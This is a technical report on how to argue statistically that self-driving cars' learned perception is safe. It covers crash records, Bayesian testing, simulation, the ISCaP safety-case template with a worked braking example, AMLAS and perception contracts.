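A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing the whole car on real roads and counting crashes, but serious crashes are rare. Jha and colleagues cite studies, including one by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which estimates of the driving needed to demonstrate acceptable safety range from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles.

The lower figure comes from the rule of three. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the fatal accident rate in the United States is a little over 10 per billion miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 10 per billion.

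Showing a modest improvement takes many more miles. If the cars' true rate is 8 per billion miles, a fleet needs to drive about 14 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 10. A stricter target also requires more driving, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold reduction in Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. Showing that cars are 100 times safer would take 30 billion miles without a fatal accident.

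### The driverless record to June 2026

Driverless cars have now covered the distance at the bottom of that range. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. By its count, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death (about three instead of 58) and 82 per cent fewer involving any injury.

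| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

For seven pedestrian crashes, the exact 95 per cent interval runs from 2.8 to 14.4. If the human figure is right, the reduction is therefore between about 84 and 97 per cent. That figure is partly an estimate, because drivers do not report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported and adjusts the injury figures to match, but it does not adjust the figures for serious injuries.

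*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. The researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, which makes Waymo's 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

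At this mileage the figures for individual crash types are much less certain. Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian, about a quarter of the human rate, but the published interval runs from 3 to 169 per cent of the human rate. Its limits match a bell-curve approximation, and an exact calculation gives roughly 1 to 130 per cent. Both intervals include the human rate, so the data for those years cannot show that Waymo hit pedestrians at a lower rate than human drivers did, though Waymo's longer record of injury crashes does show this.

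Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. At 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, human drivers would have about three in 271 million miles, so even a record of no fatal accidents over that distance would barely support a conclusion. *Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's figures, describes one fatal crash, in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

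### What crash records show about perception

The record contains about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, which puts the exact upper limit on the serious-crash rate at roughly one per 31 million miles. The rate of serious crashes caused by perception errors can be no higher than that, averaged over the places and software versions in the record.

Crash counts are much less informative about how often perception is wrong than about how often cars crash, because a perception error often causes no crash. Many crashes also have nothing to do with the driverless car's perception. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes and judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in five and possibly in another five.

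A problem may also become apparent before it appears in crash figures. According to *Data*, Waymo suspended its freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction sites, although federal records showed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction. *Data* does not establish whether the problem lay in perception or planning, and crash counts would not have distinguished the two.

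Waymo's totals combine many software releases, because separate figures would have less statistical power. This is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety, but a new release could introduce a perception fault. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether each release is safe enough, and uses the crash record to check that process afterwards.

Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Other critics argue that comparing new cars carrying expensive sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven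 cars of model years 2018 to 2021. Newer safety equipment is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Combining tests with prior confidence

Assessors of conventional software need far less testing than the rule of three requires because they also examine the design. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. The assessor states a prior confidence that the system is free of faults and assumes the worst about anything else that is unknown. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby say that if the assessor is 95 per cent confident and the system then runs for n hours without failure, it is likely to run for another 10n hours without failure.

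A simplified calculation shows where the extra hours come from. Let θ be the prior confidence that the system has no faults, in which case it never fails. If it does have a fault, let x be the probability that it nevertheless gets through the n test hours. The probability of another 10n hours without failure is then

$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)\,x^{11}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,x}$$

The assessor does not know x, so the conservative choice is the value that makes the result lowest.

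| Prior confidence in no faults | Lowest probability of another 10n hours without failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |

In this version, most of the confidence comes from the prior. A fault-free system never fails, so the first assessor would have been 95 per cent confident without any testing. Testing adds more when the prediction covers a shorter period. It raises the same assessor's confidence that the system will not fail in the next n hours to almost 99 per cent.

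### Expanding from a small fleet

An approach called bootstrapping lets a developer deploy a new system before there is enough evidence to cover its whole working life. The developer starts with a few vehicles and uses their driving record to justify adding more. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a fleet will drive 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence and the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to support that. If the year passes without failure, its 100,000 hours can support a million more. At that rate, a fleet needs five such steps to get from 10,000 hours to a billion.

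According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. He also points out that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and then falls. They compare it to the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In a city, though, many of the people bearing the early risk are pedestrians, who never chose to use the service. Their argument therefore depends on whether the initial risk estimate is sound, which in turn depends on the prior confidence.

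Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past. A software update, a new city or a change in traffic can undermine that assumption, and driverless fleets experience all three. A single failure also ends the failure-free record, although Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults improves long-run safety even when some repairs are imperfect.

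### Whether learned perception can supply the prior

Prior confidence in conventional software comes from understanding the design and checking that the code implements it. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is infeasible for learned components, because developers build them by experiment and cannot explain in detail how they work. Jha and colleagues call it reckless to assume that these components' impressive performance is robust, and expect them always to fail more often than safety-critical systems can tolerate. A pedestrian detector almost certainly has some faults, so nobody could reasonably be 95 per cent confident that it has none.

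An assessor could start from a weaker claim, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below a stated figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars and finds that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that relatively high prior confidence could make the required mileage feasible. But these results concern whole cars, in which a conventional backup can provide some of the confidence. For a learned detector on its own, most of the evidence comes from testing, and an assessor who uses the same tests to set the prior and then to update it counts that evidence twice.

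Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor's prior confidence is below a certain level, favourable test results eventually reduce their confidence that the system is reliable enough, which can make testing pointless. For learned perception, the method therefore seems more promising for assessing the car and its backup together than for justifying a very low error rate for the detector.

### Systemic faults and rare cases

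Testing is better at finding systemic perception faults, which affect a whole class of situations, than at finding unique cases. Suppose a detector always misses mirror-finished tanker lorries, and a car meets one every 100,000 miles. In three million miles, the detector will miss about 30. Those misses may hardly affect the average score, but anyone who sorts the results by vehicle type will notice them. A few million simulated miles could reveal the same fault, and the tester can make tankers appear as often as needed.

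Fixing the failures found in testing reduces a detector's failure rate less when its failures are spread over many rare kinds. Two detectors might each fail in 1 encounter in 1,000, the first through 1,000 kinds of failure that each occur once in a million encounters, and the second through a million kinds that each occur once in a billion. Three million test encounters would produce about 3,000 failures in either detector. If the developer fixes every kind observed, the first detector's failure rate falls to about 1 in 20,000, because testing has revealed 95 per cent of its kinds of failure. The second detector's rate hardly changes, because 997,000 of its kinds have yet to appear.

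The developer can tell the two apart by counting repeats. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the probability that the next encounter brings a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters. After three million encounters, the first detector has about 150 kinds seen exactly once, and the second has almost 3,000. Someone has to decide which failures count as the same kind, and that judgement is open to dispute. A pedestrian whom another car throws into the taxi's path, as in San Francisco, could count as a separate kind or as one of many partly hidden pedestrians.

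Simulation helps test rare cases that somebody has thought of, but it is much weaker at revealing unknown ones, because a simulator can produce only what its designers programmed or what it learned from data.

### How far to trust simulated sensor data

A simulator can test a planner by supplying a list of objects and their positions, but to test perception it has to generate camera images and lidar readings. Burton and colleagues warn that a network can come to depend on hidden features of the training equipment, such as a lens or an image filter. Software that generates artificial images can introduce such features too.

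Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are useful evidence of how well the software avoids known kinds of crash, but they do not measure how often it makes perception errors on the street.

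Simulated results can support a claim about real ones only if the detector behaves alike on both. Imagine pairing each real encounter with an accurate simulated copy. A real miss then means either that the detector also misses the copy or that the two results differ, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

where d is the probability that the results differ. If d could be as high as 1 in 1,000, even a billion simulated encounters without a miss cannot show a real miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

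A tester can measure d by recreating recorded encounters in the simulator and running the detector on both versions. By the rule of three, showing that d is below 1 in a million takes about three million independent pairs with no difference, and each pair requires a real encounter. A smaller comparison can still show that the simulator is good enough to find common systemic faults, which engineers can then check on a test track. But the comparison cannot show that the simulator is accurate for a situation that no car has recorded.

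## Carrying perception errors into the safety case

The main claim in a car's safety case concerns harm, such as crashes, whereas tests of its object detector measure how accurately it identifies objects. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this gap with two sample claims from the safety-case templates of Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues. One is that a car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. The other is that the object detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The templates do not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

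Without that connection, nobody can tell whether 87 per cent is good enough. As with the stop signs, a detector that briefly loses every light could score about the same as one that misses one light in eight entirely.

Salay and colleagues propose a template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), for the missing part of the argument. They follow Rushby's advice that engineers should use deduction for the steps between claims and generalise from test results only at the bottom, where evidence supports a claim directly. Every main claim in ISCaP is therefore an upper limit on a probability, and a formula derives each limit from the limits below it.

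### From crashes down to single frames

ISCaP's basic unit is the frame, which is one sensor reading, such as a camera image or a lidar scan, together with the perception system's interpretation of it. The top claim is that, in a randomly chosen frame of driving, the probability that the car crashes because of a misperception is below a set limit.

Salay and colleagues divide this probability among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern combines a driving situation in which a wrong action would cause a crash with the sequences of misperceptions that would lead the car to take that action. For example, a car is waiting to turn left while another approaches. If perception misses or misplaces the approaching car for long enough, the waiting car turns into its path. With γ for an upper limit, the total is

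$$\gamma_{\text{total}} = \gamma_{\text{rest}} + \sum_i \gamma_i$$

where γ_i is the limit for pattern i and γ_rest covers misperception crashes that fit no pattern. Developers can treat the total as a budget and allow more of it to the hazards that are hardest to control. The sum requires patterns that do not overlap, so if two of them can occur together, the analyst makes the combination a separate pattern.

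The limit for each pattern is a product:

$$\gamma_i = \gamma_{\text{exposure}} \times \gamma_{\text{misperception}} \times \gamma_{\text{crash}}$$

Exposure is the probability that a random frame ends the driving situation. The misperception rate is the probability that the situation includes one of the hazardous sequences, and the crash rate is the probability that a situation with such a sequence ends in a crash. The product of these three probabilities is valid only if the analyst has listed every hazardous sequence. Salay and colleagues suggest supporting the claim that the list is complete with a conventional safety analysis, or by simulating the situation many times and checking that every crash followed a listed sequence.

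Changing the detector mainly affects the misperception rate. That rate also varies with weather, lighting, crowding and the look of the objects, which Salay and colleagues call perception-only conditions because they affect what perception reports but not how the car moves. They suggest finding these conditions with a method such as CV-HAZOP. If condition j applies to at most a fraction s_j of the situations, and the misperception rate under it is at most m_j, then

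$$\gamma_{\text{misperception}} = \sum_j s_j\, m_j$$

Weather records or vehicle sales figures can supply some of the fractions.

The last step is to relate sequences of misperceptions to single frames, because developers score a detector one frame at a time. Salay and colleagues use a "linking expression", a formula that gives an upper bound on the probability of a hazardous sequence from the error rate per frame. The frame-level score includes only errors that matter to the hazardous sequence. For a car about to hit the vehicle in front, for example, the score depends only on whether the detector found that vehicle.

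A developer who retrains the detector has to measure the frame-level scores again, but the argument's structure stays the same and the formulas update the higher limits automatically. This helps in practice because developers retrain detectors often.

The limit for unlisted hazards is harder to justify. Salay and colleagues point to a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, and suggest the remaining 0.6 per cent as a possible basis. Crashes by human drivers are a doubtful guide to those of self-driving cars. The 0.6 per cent is also a share of crashes, whereas the formula uses a probability per frame. Converting one into the other requires the self-driving car's crash rate, which the safety case is supposed to establish.

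### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full, in which the car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle. The detector is PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data, and the test data come from KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany. They assume an operational design domain of a small city on clear summer days. The car travels at up to 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) and processes 10 frames a second. It brakes at 2.01 m/s² for comfort and 2.86 m/s² in an emergency.

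The situation begins when the car is just far enough away to brake comfortably and stop four metres short of the stopped vehicle. From top speed, that distance is 34.7 metres and the stop takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

If perception loses the stopped vehicle as the car approaches, the car stops braking and may speed up. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption that makes a collision unavoidable. It lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at 10 frames a second, and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle, with the car accelerating at 3.02 m/s² throughout. The tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses.

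They count any approach with 14 or more misses as hazardous, whether or not the misses are consecutive. If the detector misses the vehicle in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the probability of such an approach is at most

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, p^l (1-p)^{55-l}$$

To estimate p, they divided the KITTI frames with a car ahead into crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) and normal ones. They then used a 99 per cent confidence interval to add a margin for sampling error to each measured miss rate.

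| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Limit on the probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |

The misperception rate is therefore at most

$$0.973 \times 1.15 \times 10^{-5} + 0.043 \times 2.06 \times 10^{-3} = 9.98 \times 10^{-5}$$

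or about one approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues cautiously set the crash rate to 1, as if every such approach ended in a crash. For exposure, they assume a stopped vehicle at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.0022 of all frames end an approach. Multiplying the three gives

$$0.0022 \times 9.98 \times 10^{-5} \times 1 = 2.2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per frame}$$

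Crowded scenes account for almost 90 per cent of this limit because so few of the test frames were crowded, which makes the margin for sampling error large. The detector missed a slightly smaller share of vehicles in crowded scenes than in other scenes.

### What the limit means on the road

Salay and colleagues leave the result as a probability per frame. This report adds the conversions and recalculations that follow, using the paper's formulas and figures.

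At 10 frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame allows about one crash every 126 hours. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 5,000 kilometres in that time. The limit therefore allows about 320 crashes per million miles from this one hazard, more than three times the 89 in the sample claim for all crashes combined.

Some of these crashes would be slight. Fourteen is the smallest number of misses that makes contact unavoidable, so the car may touch the stopped vehicle at very low speed. ISCaP has a single severity level, but Salay and colleagues propose making parallel arguments for separate levels. The limit also leaves out other errors that could interrupt braking, such as placing the stopped vehicle in the wrong lane or judging that it is moving.

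The miss rate for crowded frames is the weakest number in the calculation. The rate of 0.045 comes from three misses in 67 frames, and the normal approximation that Salay and colleagues used for their margin is unreliable for such a small count. An exact 99 per cent interval has an upper limit of 0.154, compared with 0.110 under the approximation.

| Miss rates used | Normal | Crowded | Probability of 14 or more misses in an approach | One crash in |
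|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.0000006 | 21,000 hours |
| Published limits | 0.067 | 0.110 | 0.0001 | 126 hours |
| Exact limit for crowded scenes | 0.067 | 0.154 | 0.0016 | 8 hours |

Small changes in the miss rate have large effects because a crash requires 14 misses. Raising the rate from 0.045 to 0.110 multiplies the probability of 14 misses by almost 20,000.

A smaller problem is that the published limit uses a 3.5 per cent share of crowded scenes, taken from the whole dataset, while the formula needs the share among approaches to a stopped vehicle. Among the frames with a car ahead, 67 of 1,546 were crowded, or 4.3 per cent before any margin. Adding the same kind of margin gives 5.7 per cent, which raises the estimated crash rate by about 30 per cent.

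A developer can use the calculation to decide what to test next. If the detector had been tested on 1,479 crowded frames instead of 67 and had still missed 4.5 per cent of vehicles, the published method would give a limit of about one crash in 1,100 hours. That would be about nine times better than the current limit, without any change to the detector.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

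All these results assume that each miss is independent of the others. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it. They make a similar distinction elsewhere between rain, which they expect to disturb each frame separately, and a car that reflects poorly, which will do so throughout the approach.

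At the opposite extreme, the detector either finds a given vehicle in every frame or misses it in every frame. The probability of 14 or more misses is then simply the miss rate. With the published limits, it is

$$0.973 \times 0.067 + 0.043 \times 0.110 \approx 0.070$$

or one approach in 14. The car would crash about every 11 minutes. No real detector is likely to behave like this, since many misses depend on distance or on what happens to be in the way. But the miss rate alone cannot rule it out.

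Much milder persistence is enough to spoil the result. Suppose the detector misses 1 stopped car in 1,000 throughout the approach, and its other misses are independent. The probability of a hazardous approach then rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, which corresponds to about one crash every 11 hours. Those cars add only a tenth of a percentage point to the miss rate, far less than the 1.5-point margin for normal scenes, so the frame-level test would not reveal them. Showing that the detector persistently misses fewer than 1 car in 10,000 would require testing it on about 30,000 different cars with no such failure.

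Persistent misses also undermine the count of 14, because the tracker cannot carry forward a vehicle that the detector has never found. A car that drives on at 11.11 m/s from 34.7 metres away has about 1.2 seconds, or 12 frames, before it can no longer stop in time. A car that is still accelerating when it reaches its own comfortable braking point at 8 m/s has only about half a second, or five frames.

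If misses were independent, however, the published limit would be far too cautious. The tracker drops an object only after nine misses in a row, and 14 misses scattered over 55 frames will rarely include such a run. With independent misses at the published rates, the probability of nine in a row during an approach is about 5 in a billion, or more than two million hours between crashes. The same frame-level scores could therefore mean a crash every 11 minutes or one every two million hours, depending on how long misses last.

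The same assumption can lead a developer who works down from a safety target to set a lenient requirement. Under the binomial formula, the detector could miss the vehicle in about 3.8 per cent of frames and still keep this hazard below one crash in a million hours. A detector that missed 1 car in 100 in every frame the car appeared in could easily meet that requirement.

Analysts could add persistence to ISCaP by treating unusual cars as a separate perception-only condition with its own linking expression. If 1 per cent of stopped cars are unusual and the detector persistently misses 5 per cent of those, these misses add 0.0005 to the probability of a hazardous approach, five times the published limit. To use this in a safety case, analysts have to define "unusual" well enough to count such cars, and they cannot count kinds they have not thought of. Salay and colleagues list separate linking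 expressions for typical and atypical cars as future work.

### Requirements from engineering judgement

Other safety cases for learned perception often set the detector's requirements by judgement rather than by calculating from a crash rate. AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, organises that judgement into six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must help to meet.
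2. Turn them into requirements that a machine-learning developer can work with.
3. Specify and collect data that match those requirements.
4. Train the model and check it on internal test data.
5. Verify the model on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install the model in the system and test whether the whole system is safe.

Stages two to six each produce an argument, and AMLAS provides a pattern for it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing claims and the evidence for them. The full process calls for 34 documents or other pieces of evidence, which an assessor can use to trace what the developers did and why. Engineers connect a vehicle hazard to a detector's score in stage two, where AMLAS requires them to justify their figures but does not give them a formula.

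Borg and colleagues followed all six stages for SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking system for pedestrians on country roads. They identified two hazards. In the first, the system misses a pedestrian, which could be fatal but leaves the driver able to brake. In the second, which they call ghost braking, the system brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated ghost braking as slightly less severe but much harder for the driver to counteract.

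SMIRK's radar detects objects, and the learned component identifies which of them are pedestrians. The main requirements below apply to people on or near the road once the radar estimates that an object is less than four seconds from a collision.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | 93 per cent |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7 per cent |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1 per cent |
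| Sequences of five images | In 99 per cent, no pedestrian within 80 m goes undetected in more than one image |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 0.5 m |

Most of these figures are adapted from the requirements that Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues set in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The 93 per cent comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, though Borg and colleagues also validated it empirically. They calculated braking distances to check the four-second threshold, and reviewers from the participating organisations formally inspected the requirements. None of this shows how many pedestrians a car that meets the requirements would hit.

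Only the requirement for sequences of images addresses how long a miss lasts. If a detector missed 7 per cent of pedestrians in each image independently, it would miss the same pedestrian more than once in about 4 per cent of five-image sequences and fail the requirement. To pass, it would have to reduce its miss rate to about 3.3 per cent. But the requirement also lets the detector miss a pedestrian in every image in 1 per cent of sequences. Whether that is safe depends on how often such people are in the car's path and whether the driver brakes, which would have to be determined from the exposure and crash rates in ISCaP.

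York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has since published a broader template, the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, it covers the technology and its social setting, and shows how the whole safety argument for an AI system fits together. The perception argument forms one part of this template, but engineers still have to work out the detector's numbers.

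### From a lane-keeping target to a detector's accuracy

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive a detector's requirements from a target for the whole vehicle. The car in their study travels at 31 m/s (112 km/h) on a US highway. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

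The car must stay within its safe area of the road, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Shahbeigi and colleagues allocate 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of this to perception. They define a perception failure as a sideways position error of more than 0.66 metres that lasts more than 143 consecutive frames. A separate requirement lets the tracker extrapolate from earlier markings for at most 0.94 seconds, which corresponds to 94 frames in their other figures. This implies 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last about 1.4 seconds.

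A systematic failure, such as one caused by a gap in the training data, can recur every time the same input appears. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that limiting the probability of such a failure is not enough, so developers have to eliminate it. For failures that are only partly systematic, they assume that errors become more likely as they continue, with a growth factor of 1.05, and require the probability of failing throughout 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. From this they calculate that the detector may fail in at most 2.7 per cent of frames, which means an accuracy of at least 97.3 per cent.

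The 2.7 per cent follows if the probability of failure starts at p and each further failed frame multiplies it by 1.05:

$$p \times 1.05p \times 1.05^2p \times \dots \times 1.05^{142}p < 6 \times 10^{-10}$$

With p = 0.027, however, the factors exceed 1 after about 75 frames and so cannot be probabilities. Capping them at 1 from that point raises the limit on p to about 24 per cent. A different assumption about persistence can also make the published limit too lenient. If a failed frame is followed by another failed frame nine times in ten, a detector that fails in 2.7 per cent of frames has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁹ of failing in 143 frames in a row, which is around 14 times the permitted value.

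Shahbeigi and colleagues then adopt a minimum accuracy of 88.9 per cent instead of 97.3 per cent, which allows four times as many failed frames. They attribute the difference to protective features elsewhere in the system and to validation results, and leave the full derivations to later work. They still base their minimum recall of 91.0 per cent and minimum precision of 99.5 per cent on the stricter limit of 2.7 per cent.

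The position requirement has a simpler flaw. It limits the average squared error to 0.66 metres, but squared errors are in square metres. If the limit is read as 0.66 square metres, the typical error could be 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement permits. The average can also stay within the limit despite a single long excursion towards the next lane.

In this case study, the hazard is stated in terms of duration, but the requirements for the machine-learning developer are mostly averages over frames. A requirement limiting consecutive failures would be easier to trace to the hazard, although confirming it would require long recordings rather than separate images.

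### Doubt about the argument itself

The confidence intervals in ISCaP cover sampling error but not doubt about the argument, such as whether misses are independent or whether the analyst has found every hazardous sequence. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that confidence needs more systematic treatment throughout the template.

Even a little doubt of this kind can outweigh the calculated result. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that misses are independent and assigns the remaining 1 per cent to the extreme case in which they persist throughout the approach. The published limit for independent misses is 0.0001 per approach. The 1 per cent doubt adds 0.01 × 0.070 = 0.0007, seven times as much. More test frames of the same kind would lower the limit for independent misses but hardly affect the amount added by the doubt.

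Several researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich have worked on this problem. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines why the safety of learned components is so hard to assure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* (Burton, Hellert and colleagues, 2022) discusses how to derive acceptance criteria for a learned perception function. The approach combines estimates of overall performance with methods for finding and reducing the specific weaknesses of machine learning, both during design and in operation. It assumes that developers can identify the relevant weaknesses, as ISCaP assumes that they can identify the hazardous patterns.

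Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, develop something close to ISCaP's perception-only conditions, though they do not cite ISCaP. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, estimate the detector's reliability separately in each, and weight the estimates by how often the situations occur.

Each estimate divides into belief that the detector works, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, the three parts are

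$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. Without other information, the method counts half of the uncertainty in the detector's favour. For example, the test images contained one lorry in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The raw detection rate is zero, but the method gives an estimate of one third with an uncertainty of two thirds, which indicates that almost nothing is known.

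Herd and colleagues tested a recent version of the YOLO detector on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images.

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3 per cent |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0 per cent |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1 per cent |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0 per cent |

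The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the results for the separate situations, they got the same average but about 21 times as much uncertainty, partly because some situations had so little data.

They class fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where detection seems adequate but needs more testing. A detection rate of 25 per cent is inadequate by any reasonable standard. An exact 95 per cent interval for 5 detections out of 22 runs from about 8 to 45 per cent, so if the detections are independent, the detector is clearly worse in fog than on average. But they may not be independent. If most of the 22 people stood together in one image, their results would amount to little more than a single observation.

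The method also accounts for uncertainty about the situation. If the car estimates an 80 per cent chance that it is raining, it adds 0.8 of each success or failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of misidentifying the situation by moving some of the clear-day results into the records for other conditions. Moving even a small amount visibly raised the estimate for fog at dawn, because that record was short. A car that often confuses fog with clear weather would therefore make its record for fog look better than it should.

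CUBICS calculates the probability of missing an object, not the probability of a crash. It also gives missing a distant, mostly hidden pedestrian the same weight as missing someone directly ahead. Within each situation, it assumes that detections are interchangeable trials with a constant failure rate, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. For instance, failures could be more common for people in dark clothing at night. Dividing the data into narrower situations would help but would leave fewer observations in each.

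To use such estimates in ISCaP, a tester would have to change what counts as a trial. For the stopped-car hazard, a trial should be a whole approach to one vehicle, and the tester should record the longest run of misses and whether the tracker had already found the vehicle. The share of approaches with a dangerous run would then replace the binomial formula, and the tester would not need to assume that frames are independent. However, a 5.5-second approach would provide only one observation instead of 55. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 approach in 10,000 is dangerous would take about 30,000 separate approaches without a dangerous run, or roughly 375 hours of driving if the car met a stopped vehicle every 500 metres.

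## Proving behaviour safe when perception error stays within a bound

If engineers know how far perception can overestimate the gap to a stopped car, they can prove that the car behind it will stop in time. The proof does not have to explain how the neural network works. It replaces the network with the set of outputs engineers assume it could give in each situation, and shows that the car stays safe whichever one it receives. Engineers then test whether the real network's outputs stay within the set.

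### What a perception contract requires

The permitted outputs and the conditions under which they apply form a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a formal definition. Let x be the true state of the car and its surroundings, e the environmental conditions, such as fog, and h(x, e) the output of perception. The controller g turns an output into an action, and f(x, u) is the state that follows when the car takes action u in state x. R is a set of safe states that the car would never leave if perception were perfect. A contract M gives a set of permitted outputs M(x) for each state x in R, and it must satisfy

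$$h(x,e)\in M(x)\quad\text{for every } e \text{ in a stated range } E'$$

$$f(x,g(y))\in R\quad\text{for every } y\in M(x)$$

The upper condition, conformance, is about the network, and the lower one, correctness, is about the rest of the car. If both hold and the car starts in R, perception gives a permitted output, so the next state is also in R. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

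Permitting a larger set of outputs makes conformance easier to meet and correctness harder. If a network overestimates distances by up to 15 metres in fog and the controller can tolerate only 2 metres, no contract exists for fog, so the engineers have to improve the network, slow the car down or exclude fog from E'.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) automate part of this work in *Refining Perception Contracts*. Their algorithm adjusts a contract using recorded data and the safety requirement. They applied it to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. It identifies the conditions in which the aircraft can touch down safely, and can also find conditions that might make the flight unsafe, such as a low sun.

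### Braking for a stopped car

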